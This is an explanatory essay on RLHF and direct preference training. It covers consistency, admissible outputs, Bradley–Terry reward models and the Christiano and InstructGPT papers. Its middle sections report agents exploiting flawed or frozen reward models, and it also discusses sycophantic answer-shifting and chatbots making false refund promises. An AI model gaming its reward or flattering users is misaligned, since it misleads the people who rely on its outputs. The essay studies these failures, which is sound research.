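# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference training: what they guarantee about a language model's behaviour

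## Continuations, consistency and admissible outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare texts the model has produced and mark the better one, and training then makes texts like the better ones more probable. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year, and Anthropic, Meta and others have used it since. Some later methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, leave out the reinforcement learning and train directly on the comparisons.

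A developer might claim that a model trained in this way gives better outputs on average, that it treats similar cases similarly, or that it cannot produce some kind of output. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. Distinguishing them requires some terms, starting with those that describe how a language model produces text.

### From next tokens to whole continuations

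A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF that the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and builds up a text by repeating this step. It predicts by computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The text that follows a given prompt is called a continuation, also known as a "completion", "response" or "output".

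The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the shop will take back a kettle after 45 days. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9, then a comma 0.8, then "sorry" 0.5, the opening "No, sorry" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Each further token multiplies this by another probability, so any particular long text is very improbable. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of less than one in a billion. For most purposes it is therefore more useful to add up the probabilities of many continuations, such as all those that promise a refund in any wording.

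To sample one continuation, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, has the model compute new probabilities, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest one. Runs at temperature zero can still differ, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding in floating-point arithmetic and changing server load among the reasons.

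In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model viewed as a probability distribution over continuations for each prompt. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, similarly defines a language model as a distribution over strings. The support of a policy is the set of continuations to which it gives a probability above zero. In the usual design, the last step is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic the support contains every possible continuation. Some sampling rules shrink it, for instance by keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, but they exclude text because it is improbable, whether or not it is forbidden.

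### Fine-tuning, the reference policy and a loose term

A language model trained only on web text continues documents, and often does not answer questions. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, followed by unrelated fragments of web pages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to reproduce demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Each demonstration pairs a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y$, and training raises the answer's log-probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$.

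*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, illustrates a limit of imitation with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Preference training addresses this kind of problem by using judgements about which answers are better. It usually starts from the fine-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy, called the reference policy. A penalty for moving away from that copy limits how far training can change the model's probabilities.

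The phrase "direct preference modelling" has no fixed meaning. It can mean fitting a model that predicts which of two continuations people will prefer, and the RLHF Book uses "preference model" as another name for the reward model in RLHF. It can also mean training the policy itself on preference pairs, as DPO does. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes RLHF from DPO by the number of stages. RLHF first learns a reward function and then optimises the policy against it, whereas DPO optimises the policy directly on the preference data. The sections below cover both.

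### Four senses of consistency

Behavioural consistency means that related inputs receive suitably related outputs. These outputs are often the same, but questions about a kettle bought 20 days ago and one bought 45 days ago may need different answers. Even a repeated request can need a different output, since someone who asks twice for a poem probably wants two poems.

Suppose the shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer asks the chatbot twenty times, "Can I return a kettle after 45 days?", and it answers "no" every time, so it is consistent across repeated samples. If the customer then writes, "I bought a kettle six weeks ago and have changed my mind, can I have my money back?", and it answers "yes", it is inconsistent across paraphrases. A chatbot might answer "no" to both questions but switch to "yes" when the customer adds, "Your colleague promised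 me I could", which is a failure under user pressure. A chatbot that answers "yes" to all of these messages is consistent in the first three senses, but it fails against a stated rule because every answer contradicts the shop's policy.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a real case of the last kind. A passenger had read in a message from the airline's chatbot that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, but the airline did not allow this. According to Out-Law News, the message linked to the page with the actual policy, which ruled out requests made after travel. Checking the answer against that page would have exposed the error, whereas asking the chatbot again would not have if it gave the same answer each time.

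Consistency across repeated runs is the easiest kind to measure. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and scored each task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is designed to assess consistency separately from accuracy. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. The tasks were long and involved tools such as web browsers and databases, so small differences between runs could grow. Single answers may well be more consistent.

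The most careful evidence on paraphrases comes from Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They had a language model reword each question, filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, and checked a sample with human annotators. They also removed the randomness from sampling, so that mainly the wording varied. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points, but individual answers changed considerably more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original questions as it had by majority vote over the different wordings, yet the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the two on 23% of the questions.

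*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found something similar on multiple-choice tests, where on average 15% to 30% of questions drew two or more different answers across paraphrases. Larger models did better in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, but those tests included no current frontier model, so the exact rates are probably too pessimistic for the newest systems. The problem remains, though. Rabanser and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and still found that sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models.

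*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared responses from 42 models to open-ended prompts and found an average similarity of 0.821 among answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and answers to its paraphrases. This small drop seems to suggest that paraphrasing a prompt changes little, but the scores measure overall similarity of meaning, and two long, polite replies about a kettle can be alike in nearly everything except whether the customer gets the money.

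Consistency under user pressure is a special case of consistency across contexts, in which the question stays the same and something irrelevant around it changes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for training models on consistency, discuss sycophancy, the tendency of a model's answers to shift towards what the user appears to believe. They point out that each answer can look coherent by itself and that the fault shows only when someone compares several conversations. They therefore define consistency using a function that scores several prompts and outputs together.

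Stable answers to a repeated prompt do not guarantee stable decisions over a longer conversation. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a structured prompting technique on everyday decisions facing Korean students. The technique made repeated outputs more stable in all 12 of the newer models, but the rate at which models reversed a decision over several turns still varied widely. The scenarios are narrow, but the result is enough to show that a single consistency score would be misleading.

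### Preferences and prohibitions

Unlike the other senses of consistency, consistency with a stated rule can be broken by a single output. For a prompt $x$, let the admissible set $A(x)$ be the continuations that the rule permits. For the question about a kettle after 45 days, $A(x)$ contains "No, our limit is 30 days", a curt "no", and a suggestion to ask at the till. It excludes every continuation that promises a refund, whatever its tone.

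A preference ranks two continuations of the same prompt without establishing whether either is admissible. A reader will prefer "Yes, of course, just bring the receipt" to "yes whatever" because it is more polite, even though both are wrong. The reader will also prefer a kind refusal to a curt one when both are admissible. A collection of such pairs can therefore show a great deal about what people like without marking the boundary of $A(x)$. A prohibition marks that boundary but does not rank the answers within it.

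$A(x)$ is easy to write down for a refund window but hard for most of what people want from a model. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful answers to a medical question, and preferences are appealing largely because people can compare two answers without such a list. Rabanser and colleagues worked with rules that are easier to write down. On τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk, they checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and ways around policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules least often, although the checker was also a language model and will have made mistakes.

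### Three strengths of guarantee

Let $q(x,y)$ be a score for the quality of an output, and suppose that prompts come from some distribution $D$, such as the questions that customers typically ask. A guarantee about the policy can then take these forms:

- On average over prompts: the expected value of $q(x,y)$ is at least some number $c$.
- With a stated probability: for a prompt drawn from $D$ and an output sampled from the policy, the probability that $y$ falls outside $A(x)$ is at most $\delta$.
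- For every prompt and output: $\pi(y \mid x) = 0$ whenever $y$ is outside $A(x)$.

A high average implies neither of the others. Suppose graders mark 1,000 of the chatbot's answers out of 10. In 980 of them, the chatbot states the policy correctly and gets a 9. In the other 20, it promises refunds that the shop does not give, but the graders don't have the policy to hand and like these answers just as much, so they also give them a 9. The average is 9, and it would still be 9 if there were 500 false promises or none. If the graders instead know the policy and give every false promise a zero, an average of 9 guarantees that at most 10% of the answers contain false promises, a limit few shops would find acceptable.

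Averages also hide how severe failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that most failures of AI agents, systems that act through tools, are benign, but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

Engineers in other fields usually work with a stated probability. The same paper cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to do something comparable for AI by estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. A comment under *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on a forum for safety researchers, mentions a related measure from software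 engineering, where engineers track performance at a chosen percentile between the average case and the worst.

Testing can support a guarantee of this kind. If 3,000 independently sampled conversations contain no violation, one can say with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a thousand, but only for prompts like the ones in the test. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a million conversations will contain about a hundred violations, and these may not be spread evenly. If a single odd wording makes up one in 10,000 of the questions and fails every time, the guarantee still holds even though everyone who uses that wording gets a false promise.

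The guarantee for every prompt and output would protect those customers as well. It would not ensure usefulness, since a chatbot that can only reply "Please ask at the till" satisfies it. An ordinary softmax policy also cannot meet it without modification, because it gives every continuation, including the false promises, a probability above zero, however small.

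## Learning a reward from human comparisons: Christiano et al. (2017)

A guarantee about average quality requires a way to score it, and for most tasks nobody can write one down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to estimate such a score from people's comparisons, using simulated robots and video games. Developers later applied the same formula to language models.

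Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In a game or a robot simulation, the policy chooses an action at each step, such as pressing a button or moving a joint, and the reward is a number that measures how good the step was. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For a robot that scrambles eggs, one of the paper's examples, somebody would have to define the reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A simple definition that roughly captures the goal often leads to behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what anyone wanted.

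Demonstrations don't always help either, because a person cannot easily show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. But people can watch such a robot and recognise whether it is doing well. Rating every step would take too much of their time, since training can require hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of the behaviour of the agent (the system that acts). They used these judgements to fit a reward model, which then supplied a reward for every step.

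### Acting, comparing and fitting

The method runs three processes at once. In one, the policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward the reward model predicts. The reward model keeps changing during training, so Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that had worked with changing rewards before.

Meanwhile, the software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recorded behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. Contractors made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds on each. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. For the table-tennis game Pong, the instructions listed knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle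 as good and letting it past one's own as bad.

The third process fits the reward model to the comparisons. The updated rewards change the policy, and people then compare clips of its new behaviour. For the Atari games, the reward model was trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that judgements of recent behaviour would carry enough weight.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. To check whether comparisons lose useful information, they also fitted some reward models to the true total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

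### From comparisons to scores

The reward model has to turn "this clip is better than that one" into numbers. Christiano and colleagues did this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from match results. Each player has a score, and the probability that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model back to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952.

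Here the clips are the players. The score of clip $A$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps, $R(A) = \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$\hat{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If $A$ scores 2.5 and $B$ scores 1.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. A difference of 3 gives 0.953.

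Christiano and colleagues changed this formula by assuming that 10% of responses are random, because people sometimes slip even when one clip is obviously better. Half of the random responses favour $A$, so a difference of 1 now gives 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The prediction never goes above 0.95, however large the difference.

Training looks for rewards that make people's actual choices probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the recorded comparisons:

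$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \left[ \mu_A \log \hat{P}(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat{P}(B \succ A) \right]$$

If the person chose $A$, then $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$, and for a tie both are one half. In the example, choosing $A$ adds $-\log 0.708 = 0.35$ to the loss, and choosing $B$ adds $-\log 0.292 = 1.23$. A surprising choice adds more to the loss and so has more influence on the next adjustment. The assumption about random responses limits this influence. If $A$ is 10 points ahead and the person clicks on $B$ by mistake, the loss is about 3, whereas the unmodified formula would give 10.

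Each label applies to a whole clip, which in the Atari games has 25 steps, and people don't mark which step made it better. Fitting the reward model therefore has to divide the credit among steps, using many clips in which the same events occur in different combinations. This works if people care about the same things in the same way throughout. The Bradley–Terry model puts all items on a single scale, so if people prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability 0.731 and $B$ to $C$ with the same probability, then under the model they must prefer $A$ to $C$ with probability 0.881. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

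If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score has no upper limit. Christiano and colleagues used regularisation, a penalty on large weights in the network, to prevent overfitting. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on comparisons held back from training between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

### Scores without a zero point

Suppose someone adds a constant $c$ to the reward for every step. Two clips of $k$ steps each then gain $kc$, and the predicted preference stays the same:

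$$\frac{e^{R(A)+kc}}{e^{R(A)+kc} + e^{R(B)+kc}} = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

More comparisons of this kind would not help, because they all depend only on differences in reward. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by shifting the rewards to have an average of zero. Zero is then the average reward for the behaviour used in the calculation, so if all of that behaviour was terrible, a terrible step could still score above zero.

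The comparisons therefore don't determine a score above which an answer is acceptable. Suppose a reward model scores two of the shop chatbot's answers about the kettle at 3 and 2. Scores of −7 and −8 would predict the same choices, so a positive score doesn't indicate that the shop's policy permits the answer.

Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention, for example by setting one item's score to zero. A developer could do the same with an answer that is only just acceptable, but that choice would add information that the comparisons don't contain. It would also work only if every acceptable answer scored higher than every unacceptable one. If readers prefer a warm false promise to a curt refusal, no threshold separates the two correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends that developers judge a reward model by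 its predictions on new comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to, rather than treat its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The constant can also change which behaviour is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward gives the agent +1 per step, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Both reward functions predict the same preferences between clips of equal length.

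This reversal cannot happen if every episode lasts equally long, because then the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes, saying that the end of an episode would reveal information about the task. For example, when a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued and the task's true reward included a penalty. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing constant is one reason researchers so often fix episode length.

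### Choosing which pairs to show

When people can answer only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, it makes sense to ask informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. The three models should agree when the data make clear which clip is better, and may disagree when they don't. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three predictions varied most.

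It is doubtful that this rule helps. Some tasks went better when Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random choice. They call the rule a crude approximation to the ideal, which is to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found the rule no better than random choice in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper. The rule also slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it.

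### What the agents learned

Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a reward function, so that they could measure success. They hid the reward from the agent, even blacking out the score in the Atari games, and used it to evaluate the result. They compared learning from human labels with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They also ran the method with synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

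The first experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pole. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a task called Ant, where they did clearly better. The instructions for Ant were to prefer robots standing upright, which seems to have given the agent useful guidance early on.

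The seven Atari games were harder, and each took 5,500 human comparisons. With synthetic labels, the method matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on SpaceInvaders and Breakout, though the agents still improved a lot. Human labels gave similar or slightly worse results than the same number of synthetic ones. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained with human labels did better than agents trained by the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone and so rarely scores, but people also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

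Every curve for human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on the Atari games. Reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, and Christiano and colleagues report that learned rewards made training less stable on the robotics tasks. A gap between human and synthetic labels on one task could therefore be due to chance. The general pattern over 15 tasks is better supported. One of the authors gave the feedback on two of the robotics tasks because time was short.

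The method failed most clearly on Qbert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks while avoiding enemies. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level. With synthetic labels, the same method eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Qbert, so the difficulty probably lay in the human judgements. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. If so, people were failing to recognise good behaviour in the clips, and the method relies on their ability to do that.

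Christiano et al. also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, to do repeated backflips and consistently land upright. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent playing Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and the evidence is video rather than a score. Still, it's hard to see how the robot could have learned the backflip by accident.

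The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The scored results are all averages of the true reward, so they measure average performance but not how badly an agent sometimes behaves.

### Rewards fitted to one policy's behaviour

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. In one test, they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept the ball in play in extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of moves.

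The labels in this test were synthetic and matched the true score exactly, so the problem was which clips they covered. Clips from early in training show an agent that has learned almost nothing. They plausibly contain many missed balls and few well-played winning shots, which would have taught the reward model to penalise misses and little else. An agent that returns every ball does very well under a reward that penalises misses and ignores points won. Christiano and colleagues say only that the reward model captured part of the true reward, and that maximising this part can lead to bizarre behaviour.

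A reward model is therefore most reliable for behaviour like that in its training clips. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that behaviour and towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. New labels correct these mistakes, because people see the new behaviour and rate it poorly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally needs to continue alongside reinforcement learning.

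A reward model may not be safe to reuse once this back-and-forth is complete. Ibarz and colleagues tested this on nine Atari games, using a version of the method that also learned from human demonstrations. They froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although a finished reward model should make learning easier, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside it. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found behaviour to which the reward model wrongly assigned high reward, and their real score collapsed as the predicted reward rose.

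Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. With continuing feedback, performance sometimes dropped for a while and then recovered. This is good evidence that continuing feedback works against exploits that become common, since they then appear in the clips, but weaker evidence that it works against rare ones. People who compare 5,500 randomly chosen pairs see 11,000 clips, so behaviour that occurs in one clip out of 10,000 will turn up about once.

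McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, examined what makes a reward model fail when a new agent trains on it. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, and then five new agents on each. When the original agents practised longer, they did better, but the new agents did worse. Most of the clips then showed good running, and few showed the intermediate stages a new agent has to pass through. McKinney and colleagues think the reward models overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to agents that were still learning.

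Their other main experiment shows the mechanism more directly. An agent earns reward by staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents stayed there most of the time, so the comparisons included little of the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave places in it falsely high rewards. New agents trained on single models ranged from doing much better than the originals to earning almost no reward. When the rewards from five models were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents had performed about equally well in both cases, so their performance did not reveal that some of the reward models were bad.

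These are simple environments, and McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles and shorter practice may not help at larger scale. The effect of longer practice also did not appear in their small grid-like environments. Together with the Atari results, though, the experiments show that a policy can behave well even when the reward model it was trained on is wrong about most of what the policy never does. McKinney and colleagues suggest that such training has learned a policy and not really a reward. A later section covers a related problem, over-optimisation in language models.

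### Judging rewards or judging decisions

Knox and colleagues dispute the assumption, used in the argument so far, that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before anything bad happens, whereas the second includes a small penalty for the scrape. But most people would surely prefer the second.

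Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They measure this by regret, the amount of future reward that the agent gave up by not acting optimally. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right)$$

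The preference formula stays the same, but a clip's score is now its negative regret. If the earlier agent, which loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, starts 5 steps away, then $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it loses 2 points and has 3 steps left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away from the goal, it also loses 2 points but has 7 steps left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Because both clips have a summed reward of −2, the model based on summed rewards predicts that people will choose each with probability 0.5. The model based on regret predicts that they will choose the clip where the agent moves towards the goal with probability 0.98.

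Knox and colleagues tested which formula fits real choices by teaching people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and asking them to compare clips of it. After removing participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out data was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. Roughly, regret gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, summed reward 54%, and guessing 50%. Regret describes people's choices better, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. Policies trained with the regret formula also reached near-optimal performance more often when there were few comparisons, though with many comparisons both formulas produced near-optimal policies.

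How far this carries over to other settings is uncertain. The participants had learned the game's rewards as amounts of money, and judging by regret requires people to tell good decisions from bad ones, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. Instructions probably matter too. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the interface can lead people to judge by either regret or summed reward. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent got there, which encourages judging by summed reward. Even so, the people who labelled Enduro favoured progress towards overtaking before it had earned any points, as one would expect if they were judging decisions.

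If people do judge by regret, the network that Christiano and colleagues called a reward model approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. An action's optimal advantage is the negative of its regret, so it is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every worse one.

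Using the exact advantage as a reward does not change which policies are best. A policy that always takes the best action collects a total of zero, and any other policy collects less. Learning also becomes easier, because the reward for each step already shows whether the action was right. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the method works so well with a poor model of human preferences.

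But a learned approximation contains errors, and the arbitrary constant again affects what the agent does. If either gives some loop of actions a positive total, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating the loop and never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the action it rated highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks with simulated preferences, and the total of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

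Knox and colleagues argue that the same code works for language models under either interpretation, because developers usually treat each reply as a separate decision. Under the regret interpretation, however, the score estimates how far a reply falls short of the best one available. The natural zero on this scale is the score of that best reply, but developers cannot locate it from comparisons, because a constant added to every score still cancels. Even if they could, zero would not mark the limit of what is acceptable. A curt but correct refusal would score below zero whenever a kinder one was possible, and if every available reply were unacceptable, the best of them would still score zero.

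## Applying the learned reward to a language model: Ouyang et al. (2022)

The method of Christiano and colleagues can be applied to a language model by treating each token as an action and a whole continuation as the clip that people judge. OpenAI researchers first did this for short passages of fiction and for summaries. In 2022 they extended it to the requests customers sent to GPT-3, then the company's largest language model, and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

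### Two earlier attempts with text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Contractors saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the best. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 86% to 88% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues also penalised the model for moving away from the original, because a model trained on the reward alone drifts into incoherent text.

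Summaries were harder. With 60,000 human choices, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source while skipping irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to a copy of the source's first three sentences. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with their labellers on only 46% of the four-way choices, but with each other on about 60%.

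Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore worked much more closely with the labellers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. Labellers now agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons, again mostly of Reddit summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by people 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, which had only imitated human summaries, 43% of the time.

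### Demonstrations and rankings

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same procedure to almost anything a customer might type instead of a single task. They hired about 40 contractors through a screening test that measured how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most prompts for the later stages came from customers who had tried an early version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Nearly half asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, and about an eighth were open questions. More than 96% of the data was in English.

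In the first step, the contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them. The contractors also had to write most of the prompts, since few customers had sent instructions to the original GPT-3. After one pass through the data, the models began to overfit and predicted unseen demonstrations less well. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes because people preferred the resulting answers, so even at this step, accuracy at predicting demonstrations was a poor measure of what people wanted from a model.

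The second step used about 33,000 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, mostly from fine-tuned models. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. This saves the labeller a lot of reading, but the pairs overlap. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model met each response several times and overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The loss is

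$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the response the labeller ranked higher, and $y_l$ the one ranked lower. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine responses doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four.

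Suppose a labeller ranks four answers to the question about the kettle, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the same order. The scores differ by 1 in three pairs, which add 0.313 each to the loss, by 2 in two pairs, which add 0.127 each, and by 3 in one pair, which adds 0.049. The average over the six pairs is 0.207. If the reward model had swapped the scores of the best two answers, the average would be 0.374.

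The researchers built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They used it for policies of every size, including the 175-billion-parameter one, because larger reward models needed more compute and trained less stably. They also set the arbitrary constant in its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore means only that the reward model rates a response above the average demonstration.

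Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about which response was better 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. To test whether reward models could predict the preferences of people outside their training data, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the new group's choices correctly, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the groups in the training data and 50% expected from guessing.

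The reward model predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. It was wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs, though many of these were presumably close calls. The test covered only contractors who had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so it is weak evidence about what anyone else would prefer.

### One score for a complete response

In the third step, the policy was trained on about 31,000 customer prompts, for which nobody wrote answers or ranked responses. In each episode, the policy writes one response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, so each prompt came up about eight times.

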